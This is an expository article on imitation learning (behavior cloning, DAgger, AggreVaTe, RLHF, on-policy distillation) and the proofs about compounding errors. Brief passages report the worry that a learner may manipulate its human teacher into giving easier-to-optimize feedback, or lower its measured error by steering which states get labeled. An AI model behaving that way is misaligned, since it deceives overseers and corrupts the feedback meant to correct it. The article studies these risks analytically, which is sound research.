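# Learning from one's own mistakes: what changes when humans label only the states a learner reaches

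## Background: learning from labels on one's own mistakes

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, usually a person. Driving illustrates its standard difficulty. Suppose a good driver keeps to the center of the road while a camera records the view, and a program learns to steer only from these recordings, by matching each view with the driver's steering angle. The recordings contain no views from the edge of the road because the driver never went there. When the program drives, it will eventually drift a little and encounter a view for which it has no example.

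In 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University addressed the lack of recovery examples in human driving while training ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he describes software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course. The software then calculated the steering that would bring the van back in each case. NVIDIA's engineers did something similar with two extra cameras, left and right of center. Without examples of recovery, according to *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), the car "will slowly drift off the road". Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that copying human driving logs is still the dominant way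 to train models that go straight from sensor data to a planned path. They say that collecting more logs does not by itself fix the lack of recovery examples.

Pomerleau's method works because we can calculate how a road would look from a meter to the left. Most tasks offer no way to calculate what a mistake will look like, let alone how to recover from it. The alternative is to let the learner make its own mistakes and have someone label them.

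A *state* is the situation a learner acts in, and a *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A *demonstration* records the states an expert reached and the actions the expert took there. A *correction* is a label giving the action the expert would take in a state the learner reached. Data are *on-policy* when the current learner's behavior produced the states, and *off-policy* when someone else or a much earlier version of the learner produced them.

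Write $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states that a policy meets when it runs, $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ for the penalty when $\pi$ departs from the expert in state $s$. Behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on demonstrations, looks for the policy that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

the average penalty over the expert's states. What matters on the road is

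$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

the average over the learner's own. The formulas differ in one subscript, but in the second one the policy appears twice: it sets the penalty in each state, and it also sets which states enter the average. Nobody can write down $d_\pi$ in advance for a complicated system, so the only way to sample from it is to run the policy and see where it ends up.

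### Two training loops

The best-known method built on this idea is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011).

1. Start with an empty data set and any initial policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form the acting policy $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, a mixture of the expert and the current learner.
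3. Run $\pi_i$ for a number of episodes and record every state it visits.
4. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
5. Add the new pairs of state and expert action to the data from all earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole collection by supervised learning, and go back to step 2.
7. After $N$ rounds, keep whichever policy does best on validation.

The mixing parameter $\beta_i$ is the share of steps on which the expert is in control. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains that a weighted coin flip at each step decides whether to carry out the expert's action or the learner's. The formula does not average the two actions, since averaging "swerve left" with "swerve right" would steer straight into the obstacle. The expert provides the label in either case. Ross and colleagues typically set $\beta_1=1$,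 so the first round collects ordinary demonstrations and produces a behavior clone. Afterwards $\beta_i$ can shrink gradually, which keeps out many early mistakes that a better policy would never repeat, or it can drop straight to zero, a simpler version that often worked best in practice. They proved that if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes at little added cost, total cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas with cloning it can grow with the square of the length.

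Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also puts people's judgments on the learner's own behavior, in a different form. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error toward a numerical reward, and RLHF replaces a hand-written reward with one fitted to human answers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a generic version:

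1. Start with a policy, an untrained reward model and a store of sample behavior.
2. Draw queries from the store, usually pairs of behavior segments. For a chatbot, a pair is two answers to the same prompt.
3. Ask a person which of the two is better.
4. Refit the reward model $R$ to all the answers so far.
5. Run the current policy and add what it does to the store.
6. Update the policy toward behavior that $R$ scores highly, and go back to step 2.

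Step 4 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the chance that a person prefers behavior $\tau_1$ to behavior $\tau_2$ to be

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\right)}.$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and as the gap between their scores widens, the higher-scoring option becomes more likely to be chosen. Fitting $R$ means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

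DAgger and RLHF both run the learner, show people what it did, retrain and repeat. But a DAgger label contains the right action, whereas an RLHF label contains only a ranking. A person comparing two bad answers can pick the better one without showing what a good answer would have been. The RLHF policy also learns from people indirectly, because it trains against the reward model's scores, and most of those scores are for behavior that no person looked at.

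### What the word "on-policy" leaves open

Imitation learning researchers borrowed "on-policy" from reinforcement learning, where it describes algorithms that train only on recently generated experience. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call DAgger an on-policy approach because the learner's behavior supplies the inputs while the expert supplies the actions. Writers on language models can use the term more strictly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, count answers from earlier versions of a model as off-policy for the current one. They note that rescoring an old answer updates the labels but leaves the states out of date. By that standard, much of DAgger's data set is off-policy after a few rounds, because DAgger keeps the data from every round.

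The word also covers less than it seems to. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) uses it only for the source of the training histories and treats the format of the feedback separately. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) makes the same distinction, sorting common training methods by "state source" and "signal source". For a learner that people correct, we need to ask not only who produces the states and who supplies the labels, but also who chooses which states get labels.

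In DAgger as published, the expert labels every state the learner visits. This takes a lot of expert time, so most practical systems collect labels for only some states. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a driving model on logs from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where a driver or safety tester sat behind the wheel and took over when necessary. The logs yielded 11,162 takeover segments after filtering, and problems with navigation and lane changes caused more than two thirds of the raw takeovers. The model's driving produced the states leading up to each takeover, but the human decided which moments to correct, so the logs contain no corrections for bad habits that never alarmed anyone.

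The learner can also choose what gets labeled. Osa and colleagues describe a method in which the robot requests a demonstration whenever its confidence in its planned action drops below a threshold, although the teacher can also step in without being asked. The counterpart in RLHF is active learning, where the system picks the comparisons its reward model is most uncertain about. Letting the learner choose saves human effort, and it makes the supply of labels depend on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty.

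The label need not come from a person. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores or continues it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the appeal with chess. A beginner watching a grandmaster sees excellent moves in positions the beginner will rarely reach, and playing alone gives one result per game with no hint of which move lost it. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves. In robotics, Rowe and colleagues similarly use DAgger without human labels. Their teacher is a driving policy that was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and reads the positions of other cars directly, while the student must work from rendered images.

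The table places four methods on the three questions. The columns on states and labels follow Nie's scheme, with RLHF added.

| Method | Who produces the states | Who chooses which get labels | Who supplies the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (for language models, supervised fine-tuning or SFT) | The expert | Nobody: every recorded state has one | The expert, as actions |
| DAgger | The learner, with the expert in control for a share $\beta$ of the steps | Nobody in the original: every visited state gets one | The expert, as actions |
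| On-policy distillation | The student model | Usually nobody: the teacher covers each sampled answer | A teacher model, as token scores or continuations |
| RLHF | The learner, in its current or earlier versions | A query rule, sometimes based on the reward model's uncertainty | People, as comparisons that a reward model extends to further answers |

Moving from behavior cloning to DAgger changes little besides who produces the states, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the states. Moving from SFT to RLHF changes several things at once. If an RLHF model is more flattering or more cautious than an SFT model, comparing the two alone does not show whether the cause is the states, the selection, the comparisons or the reward model.

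### A half-written answer as a state

The equivalent of "drifting toward the edge of the road" is less obvious for a program that writes text. A language model produces one token at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and on everything it has written so far. In Nie's notation, the state at step $t$ is $s_t=(x,y_{<t})$, the prompt $x$ together with the unfinished answer $y_{<t}$. The next token is the action, and appending it produces the next state, so everything in the state except the prompt is the model's own output.

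An early mistake then becomes part of every later state. Song and Zheng give the example of a student model that takes a wrong step partway through a math problem. The teacher's solution no longer shows how to continue, because it follows from lines the student did not write. SFT on a thousand teacher solutions trains the model to continue from correct steps, but doesn't directly teach it what to write after a wrong one.

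In a real example from Thinking Machines, a question asks how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, and the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, treats the question as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong. When a much larger teacher scores the student's text, it gives heavy penalties to the tokens that begin the misleading lines of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from that reasoning, so a label on the last line alone would have missed where the student went wrong.

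Experiments confirm that models write worse after their own errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a test that planted mistakes in a model's record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the rate of planted mistakes rose, and larger size did not help among models that answer without reasoning first. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models failed attempts on 8 reasoning tasks, and performance dropped by 10 to 20 percent. New attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old error, even when the model had correctly identified the attempt as wrong. Errors are harder to undo in text than in driving, because a false step stays in the model's context after the model retracts it, while a car that steers back to the center is no longer affected by its error.

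Agents, language models that use tools over many turns, accumulate more of this history. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) notes that drift can enter through any part of it, including the agent's earlier thoughts and the environment's replies. To counter this, the student starts the task and an expert model takes over at a random turn, so chance determines which states are labeled. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) includes a similar option, in which the student writes the beginning and the teacher completes it.

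### What a difference in values would look like

All of this concerns skill, meaning how well the learner does its task. Whether the same training also shapes the learner's values is harder to determine, and "values" can have philosophical meanings that an experiment can't test. For an experiment, it is enough to define a policy's values as the dispositions it shows in situations unlike its training data. Two policies can earn the same score on the task and still behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

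Pomerleau came across a crude example when he trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right side. The network drove well in the training direction but swerved from one side of the road to the other on the way back. Its internal detectors for the road were weak, and it had relied mostly on the position of the ditch. On the training stretch, following the road and keeping the ditch on the right require the same steering, so no score from that stretch could have shown which one the network had learned.

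Calling that a value is a bit generous, since the van was just driving badly on its return trip. A more telling case is a policy that stays competent in the new situation but uses its competence differently. For example, two chat models might score equally on a math test, but when a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, one regularly keeps its answer and the other regularly changes it. If neither model's training included such a user, the models differ in values in the measurable sense, whatever happens inside them.

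To attribute such a difference to labels on the learner's own states, an experimenter has to use the same expert for both learners, match their task scores, and test them in situations unfamiliar to both. A driver trained with DAgger will outperform a behavior-cloned one at the edge of the road because its data include the edge. That is a gain in skill from wider data rather than a change in values.

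There is a decent argument that labeling a learner's own mistakes makes a real difference. Many rules fit flawless demonstrations equally well, and a learner that has picked up the wrong one may eventually reach a state where the rules lead to different actions. A correction there distinguishes between them, which no number of flawless demonstrations would do. But the learner receives corrections only in the states it reaches. If the van never drives the return leg, a network that follows the ditch can perform very well through many rounds of DAgger.

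Some mistakes also go unlabeled because of how states are selected for labeling. A robot that asks for help only when unsure will not ask when it is confidently wrong, and a car whose driver corrects it only when startled will keep the faults that don't startle the driver. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a more serious worry from the RLHF debate, that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimize. This can happen without any intent by the agent if training favors whatever lowers the measured error.

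Two questions remain. The first is whether training on labels for states the learner reaches produces different behavior in unfamiliar situations than training on fixed demonstrations, when the expert and task score are the same. The second is whether the learner's behavior can influence which states people label, so that its measured error falls while its mistakes remain.

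## Proofs that corrections stop errors from compounding

If a learner disagrees with the expert on one percent of the states in a test, how much harm those errors do depends on whose behavior produced the states. Theorems from 2010 and 2011 prove the two growth rates already mentioned, quadratic in the length of the task for cloning and linear for DAgger with an expert who can recover from mistakes with little further loss. The theorems' assumptions are open to dispute, though, and they include more than having an expert who labels mistakes.

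### What one percent can cost a behavior clone

A task lasts $T$ steps, its *horizon*, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$ from start to finish, and $\epsilon$ for the error rate, the share of states in which the learner picks a different action from the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that if $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states, then

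$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

In *Behavioral Cloning*, a lecture at Heidelberg University, Sokolov (2018) bounds the learner's extra cost by treating the steps before and after its first mistake separately. Until that mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state the expert could have reached, where its training error still applies. Afterward it could be in any state, and we don't know how it will behave there, so we assume the maximum cost of 1 for every remaining step. If $\epsilon_t$ is the error rate at step $t$, the chance that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, and the mistake affects at most $T$ steps. The $\epsilon_t$ add up to $T\epsilon$, so the extra cost is at most $T\times T\epsilon$.

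The assumption of maximum loss is roughly right for some tasks. Ross and colleagues quote an example that Kääriäinen gave at a workshop in 2006. A program labels a sequence of items with 0s and 1s, using the previous label to help predict the next one. The previous label is always correct during training, but when the program runs on its own, it has only its previous prediction.

Sokolov works through a simple version in which the correct label never changes. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the program repeats the label it received, and with probability $\epsilon$ it switches. If it received the right label, it makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$, just as in training. If it received a wrong one, it stays wrong with probability $1-\epsilon$. The chance of being wrong after $t$ steps is then

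$$\tfrac12\left(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\right),$$

and adding this up over the sequence gives the expected number of mistakes,

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, the formula gives about 28.7 expected mistakes, compared with 1 if errors were independent. By the hundredth label, the program is wrong 43 percent of the time, although it is still 99 percent accurate whenever the previous label is correct. Better training that cuts $\epsilon$ to 0.001 still leaves 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

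Sokolov's other example has only three states, and the learner's cost reaches the full $T^2\epsilon$. The expert starts in state $s_0$, moves to $s_1$ and stays there for the rest of the task, so it never visits $s_2$. The learner takes the wrong action in $s_0$ with probability $\epsilon T$. This moves it to $s_2$, where it keeps taking the wrong action. Since $s_0$ makes up only one in $T$ of the expert's states, the learner's error rate on those states is $\epsilon T\times 1/T=\epsilon$. Its expected cost is $\epsilon T\times T=T^2\epsilon$. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the learner always gets the first step wrong but agrees with the expert on the other 99 of the expert's states. It scores 99 percent on the test and has the maximum cost of 100.

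A high error rate can also be harmless. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, analyzed cloning at the same time as Ross and Bagnell, but without assuming that the expert always acts the same way in the same state. In their example, an expert tosses a coin to choose between two equally good actions. A learner that always picks one of them disagrees with the expert half the time and loses nothing. Their bound for arbitrary experts is looser, proportional to $T^2\sqrt\epsilon$. If the expert is close to optimal, the bound is proportional to $\epsilon$ again, but with a factor of $T^3$.

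*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) advises treating $T$ as the length of time over which one mistake can do damage. If a drive involves a hundred thousand steering decisions but the effects of a bad one die out after twenty steps, the relevant $T$ is closer to twenty. The bound is a worst case, and later work found conditions under which cloning avoids it.

### Replacing the expert one step at a time

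The bound for learners with low error on their own states needs one more quantity. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the expert handle every step after that. The *recovery cost* $u$ is the largest possible value of

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))$$

over all actions and all states the learner can reach. In words, it is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues proved, as their Theorem 2.2, that if $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on its own states, then

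$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon.$$

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time.

1. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be a hybrid in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert acts for the rest. Then $\pi_{1:0}$ is the expert and $\pi_{1:T}$ is the learner.
2. Write the learner's extra cost as a sum of differences between neighboring hybrids. Everything in between cancels:
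$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right].$$
3. Compare two neighbors. In both, the learner controls the first $t-1$ steps, so both arrive at step $t$ with the same distribution of states, and it is the learner's distribution. In both, the expert controls everything after step $t$. The only difference is who acts at step $t$.
4. If the learner and the expert would choose the same action there, the two hybrids cost the same. If not, the learner's choice adds at most $u$. They disagree with probability $\epsilon_t$, so the expected difference is at most $u\epsilon_t$.
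5. Add up the $T$ differences. The $\epsilon_t$ sum to $T\epsilon$, which gives $uT\epsilon$.

With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ again, if $u=1$, the learner's total cost is at most 1 more than the expert's, as we would expect if mistakes were independent. If a typical mistake takes the expert five costly steps to undo, so that $u=5$, the extra cost is at most 5. If $u=100$, the bound is 100, the same as the $T^2\epsilon$ bound for a behavior clone. This bound is trivial, because no policy can cost more than 100 over 100 steps.

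In Kääriäinen's example $u$ is 1, because the expert gives the right label no matter what came before. If the program had a 1 percent error rate on sequences containing its own predictions, it would make one mistake per hundred labels instead of 28.7, but that error rate is hard to achieve.

The same argument shows where the extra factor in the cloning bound comes from. The cancellation in step 2 works for any two policies, as Ross and Bagnell prove in general form in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014). So we can reverse the order and let the expert act first, with the learner taking over later. Each comparison now happens in a state from the expert's distribution, where a behavior clone has a low error rate. But after each mistake the learner, not the expert, chooses the remaining actions, which in the worst case can add as much as $T$ to the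 total cost. Putting $T$ in place of $u$ gives $T^2\epsilon$.

### Training on states that keep changing

Theorem 2.2 assumes the learner already has a low error rate on the states it reaches. Ordinary training can't minimize this error rate directly, because every change to the policy also changes which states the learner reaches.

Ross and Bagnell proposed a solution in 2010, forward training, which learns a separate policy for each step. Bagnell explains it with a driving game. The first policy is trained on what the teacher does at the starting positions. That policy then drives for one step, the teacher takes the wheel, and the second policy is trained on what the teacher does from there. Next, both policies drive in turn before the teacher takes over again, and the process repeats for each remaining step. Each policy is used on the same distribution of states it was trained on, so the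 $uT\epsilon$ bound applies. But a task with ten thousand steps needs ten thousand policies, and nobody can use the result until the last one is trained.

DAgger trains a single policy for all steps. Its proof relies on online learning, a branch of theory about making repeated choices when the test keeps changing. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$. It then finds out the loss function $\ell_i$ for that round and pays $\ell_i(\pi_i)$. The loss functions may change in any way at all, and an opponent who wants the learner to fail may even choose them. *Regret* is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy, chosen afterwards with full knowledge of every round:

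$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can represent. A method has *no regret* if $\gamma_N$ falls to zero (or below) as the number of rounds $N$ grows. Such a method may still have a high loss in every round if every fixed policy would have had a loss about as high.

Ross and colleagues define the loss in round $i$ as the penalty for disagreement on the states that round's policy visited:

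$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The learner's own policies now take the place of the opponent, since each policy determines the states used to compare it with all the others. The loss of $\pi_i$ under its own loss function is its error on its own states, which is the quantity Theorem 2.2 requires. Training on all the data so far means picking the policy with the lowest total loss over all previous rounds, a strategy called Follow-the-Leader in online learning. Theorists already knew that Follow-the-Leader has no regret if the losses are strongly convex, meaning roughly that each is shaped like a bowl with some minimum curvature. With such losses, one more round of data can hardly move the minimum of the total loss after many rounds.

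Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. By the definition of regret, the learner's policies have an average error of $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on their own states. At least one policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence is no worse than this average, so its error on its own states is at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$.

This simple version assumes that the learner is in full control when it collects data. Theorem 4.1 in the paper also covers rounds in which the expert takes a share $\beta_i$ of the steps:

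$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi)]\le\epsilon_N+\gamma_N+\frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\left[n_\beta+T\sum_{i=n_\beta+1}^{N}\beta_i\right].$$

Here $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, and $n_\beta$ is the number of rounds in which the expert's share exceeds $1/T$. The last term accounts for collecting states while the expert is partly in control. If the expert acts only in the first round, the bracket equals 1 and the term is $2\ell_{\max}/N$. Theorem 3.1 is a simpler consequence. If the loss is strongly convex, $\beta_i$ follows a suitable schedule, and the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $T$, then some policy in the sequence has an error of at most $\epsilon_N+O(1/T)$ on its own states. Combining this with Theorem 2.2 bounds the extra cost by $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, after roughly $uT$ rounds.

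These results also assume unlimited episodes in every round. With a fixed number per round, the guarantee on error takes on the order of $T^2\log(1/\delta)$ rounds, where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For $T=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 30,000 rounds before any constants. In the authors' racing game, 15 rounds were enough, so the theory is much less useful for predicting how many rounds DAgger needs than for explaining why it works.

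### A good policy somewhere, if one exists

As Bagnell states the result, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve, or at some point the learner produces a policy that matches the teacher with about $T\epsilon$ errors.

That policy may not be the last one, so Ross and colleagues suggest either keeping the policy with the lowest error on its own states or drawing one at random from the whole sequence and running it for an entire episode. According to Ross and Bagnell's 2014 paper, the guarantee also covers the last policy if the distribution of visited states stabilizes during training, which does not always happen. Bagnell says that in practice the last policy is often good enough.

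The other possibility is easier to overlook because $\epsilon_N$ looks like a small number, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is. It is the error of the best available policy on all the states the learner reached, including the strange ones its early versions got into. Sometimes no available policy does well on those states. The student driver in Rowe and colleagues' work, for instance, sees only images. If a parked truck hides a cyclist whose position the teacher knows, no amount of correction will teach the student to brake when the teacher does.

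Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, construct a case where the learner never improves. From the starting state, going left leads to a state where the learner stays until the end of the episode, and going right leads to another such state. The learner has only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the start, then chooses right in the left-hand state and left in the right-hand one. In an episode of 100 steps, "always left" is wrong on 99 of the states it visits, and "always right" is wrong on all 100. After a round of "always left", almost all the new labels match "always right", and after a round of "always right", they all match "always left". In hindsight, one of the two policies would have been wrong on no more than half of the collected states. The learner is wrong on at least 99% of them, so its regret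 per round is at least 0.49 however many rounds it plays.

Li and Zhang avoid this problem by having the learner choose randomly between its policies at every step, which makes the loss linear in the mixing probabilities and limits regret. In their example, the learner picks a policy by coin toss at each step and is right half the time. A learner with zero regret would still be bad, because no mixture of the two policies imitates this expert well.

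They also point out a gap between the theorem and ordinary practice. Counting disagreements gives a loss that jumps abruptly, so programmers train on a smooth substitute. If no available policy can match the expert, minimizing the substitute can select a very different policy from the one with the fewest disagreements. The theorem fits neural networks even less well, because their losses are not convex. Bagnell says that formal results exist only for settings with known no-regret learners, such as linear predictors, though he finds DAgger remarkably effective in other settings too.

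The $\epsilon$ in $T^2\epsilon$ and the $\epsilon_N$ in $uT\epsilon_N$ are therefore different numbers, and comparing only the factors in front of them makes DAgger look better than it is. Suppose $T=100$, $u=1$, and a behavior clone has an error rate of 0.1 percent on the expert's states. The clone's bound is 10, and DAgger's is lower only if $\epsilon_N$ is below 10 percent, which is $T/u = 100$ times the clone's error rate. With $u=50$, $\epsilon_N$ must be below 0.2 percent, or twice the clone's error rate. A learner could easily exceed that if it has trouble choosing the right action in the states its mistakes lead to.

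### Bad advice and mistakes nobody can undo

In the theorems, the expert is a function that returns an action for every state. People are less reliable, especially in states they would never have gotten into themselves. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), a paper on robot learning, constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give corrections. One common remedy, HG-DAgger, lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control. This probably improves the labels, but long stretches of expert control can carry the robot far from the states its policy would have reached, which step 3 of the proof needs.

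The theorem still holds when the labels are poor. If $\pi^*$ stands for whatever the person actually advises, good or bad, the bound compares the learner with someone who follows that advice. If a driving instructor gives excellent advice on the open road but panics at the edge of a ditch, DAgger teaches the learner to copy those panicked reactions. The recovery cost $u$ also goes up, because it depends on how well this instructor recovers, not on how well anyone could.

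Even perfect labels are not enough if a mistake is irreversible. Ross and Bagnell's 2014 paper describes learning to drive near a cliff. DAgger counts all disagreements with the expert equally, and once the car has gone over the edge, the expert chooses to go straight, which is easy to imitate. In an episode of 100 steps, a policy that drives off the cliff immediately disagrees with the expert once, so its error rate is 1 percent. A policy that stays on the road but steers slightly differently on five steps has an error rate of 5 percent. A developer who keeps the policy with the lowest measured disagreement will therefore keep the one that drives off the cliff. This does not contradict Theorem 2.2, since $u$ is about 100 here and the bound rules out nothing. But it shows that a learner can lower its measured error by changing which states get labeled, without driving any better.

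Ross and Bagnell's remedy, AggreVaTe, replaces the label "what I would do here" with the cost of doing something else:

1. Run the learner and interrupt it at a random step.
2. Try some action in the state it has reached.
3. Let the expert finish the episode, and record the total cost from that action onward.
4. Add the result to the data from earlier rounds, and train the policy to choose actions with low recorded cost.

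Going over the cliff now has a very high cost in the data, and $u$ disappears from the bound. The term that replaces it is $T$ times how much more the best available policy would cost than the lowest-cost action in each state, measured on the states the learner visited. However, each example requires an entire episode, from which DAgger would have produced $T$ labels. The bad actions also have to be tried, which is fine in a simulator but risky near a real cliff.

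AggreVaTe can teach a learner to choose actions that work only for the expert, because the costs in its data are those the *expert* would incur from each state. The paper that introduced it illustrates this with two roads to the same destination. The short one is narrow, with cliffs on both sides, and the long one is safe. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so the recorded costs favor it. If no policy available to the learner can stay on the narrow road, the learner still heads for it and eventually falls off, even though it could have driven the long road safely.

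The choice of loss causes a related problem in language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) study training in which the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information such as an error message or the correct solution. In their example, three possible answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The teacher is better than the student on average because it gives the best answer more often, but it gives the answer worth 0.5 much less often than the student does. Minimizing the reverse KL divergence, a common measure of the gap between two distributions, pushes the student away from the answer worth 0.5. Some of that probability can go to the answer worth 0, so the student gets worse while moving toward a better teacher. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by using forward cross-entropy, a loss that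 trains the student to give high probability to what the teacher would write next. They prove that, under standard assumptions, small steps toward a better teacher then improve the student. They also prove a bound on regret.

They also count the disagreement that follows each token when scoring it, which matters for the cliff. Common methods count only the disagreement at the token itself. In a two-step example, training with the common method ends with an expected reward of 1/3, while training that also counts later disagreement reaches 2/5. Counting later disagreement lets the student learn that an early token caused problems later. In principle, it also favors tokens that lead to text on which the teacher is easy to match, even if that text is bad.

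### States that carry no weight

The error rates, average losses and total costs in these theorems come from states that some policy visited. A state that neither the expert nor any policy in the sequence ever reaches has zero weight in each round's loss, in $\epsilon_N$ and in the total cost, so changing the learner's behavior there would leave every number in the theorem the same. Changing the expert's label there would not affect the losses or total costs either, but it could change the recovery cost $u$. That cost is a maximum over all actions, and a wrong action that the learner never took might lead the expert to that state.

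In Sokolov's three-state example, behavior cloning gives $s_2$ no weight, and the clone's bad behavior there ruins the whole task. DAgger gives $s_2$ weight once the learner reaches it, so the expert's corrections can fix that behavior. But DAgger would leave the learner's behavior arbitrary in a fourth state that neither the expert nor the learner visited during training, just as cloning does in $s_2$.

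Rare states have almost as little influence. A situation that occurs for one step in one of every thousand 100-step episodes makes up 1 in 100,000 of the learner's states, so getting it wrong every time adds 0.00001 to the error rate. This is reasonable if the aim is to do well on average. If people later use the product where the situation is common, the states come from a new distribution and the old bound no longer applies.

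The proofs therefore don't cover a policy's values, which show in situations unlike the training data. A clone and a DAgger-trained learner with the same low error on their own states would get the same guarantee, even if they behaved in opposite ways on an unfamiliar road. Their behavior there depends on how they generalize from the labeled states, and the regret argument doesn't restrict that.

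## Proofs about when static demonstrations are enough

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound takes a clone's error rate as given and limits how much worse than the expert the clone could perform. It doesn't cover how many demonstrations it takes to get a good clone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under fairly standard assumptions, a clone needs no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one, and that corrections cannot improve on this in general. Later papers show that corrections do better, sometimes by enormous margins, when one of those assumptions fails.

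The notation in this work differs slightly from Ross and Bagnell's. The horizon is $H$, the recovery cost is $\mu$, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, so higher is better. The total reward in any episode is at most $R$. The learner receives $n$ complete demonstrations and picks a policy from a finite set $\Pi$. The expert always takes the same action in the same state. Its policy is in $\Pi$, an assumption called *realizability*.

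The clone is the policy with the lowest *log loss* on the demonstrations,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)},$$

where $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and the expert's action at step $h$ of demonstration $i$. Language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

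The horizon $H$ does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 10.6, so 848 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 10 percent of $R$, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ can be as large as $H$, and the absolute shortfall grows in proportion to $H$. Theorists had previously proved linear growth for general sets of policies only with interactive methods such as DAgger.

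### Why the horizon drops out

The older analysis first shows that after $n$ demonstrations the clone's error rate per step is at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$, then that a clone with error rate $\epsilon$ loses at most $RH\epsilon$. Foster and colleagues point out that neither bound can be tightened on its own, but the two bounds are tight for different clones.

If a clone agrees with the expert throughout all $n$ demonstrations, the chance that a new episode contains any disagreement is at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$. The error rate per step can be that high only if the disagreements fill whole episodes, and an episode full of mistakes still loses at most $R$ in reward. The factor $H$ matters only when a single mistake ruins an episode, and then the error rate per step is $H$ times lower because the clone makes no mistakes on the other steps.

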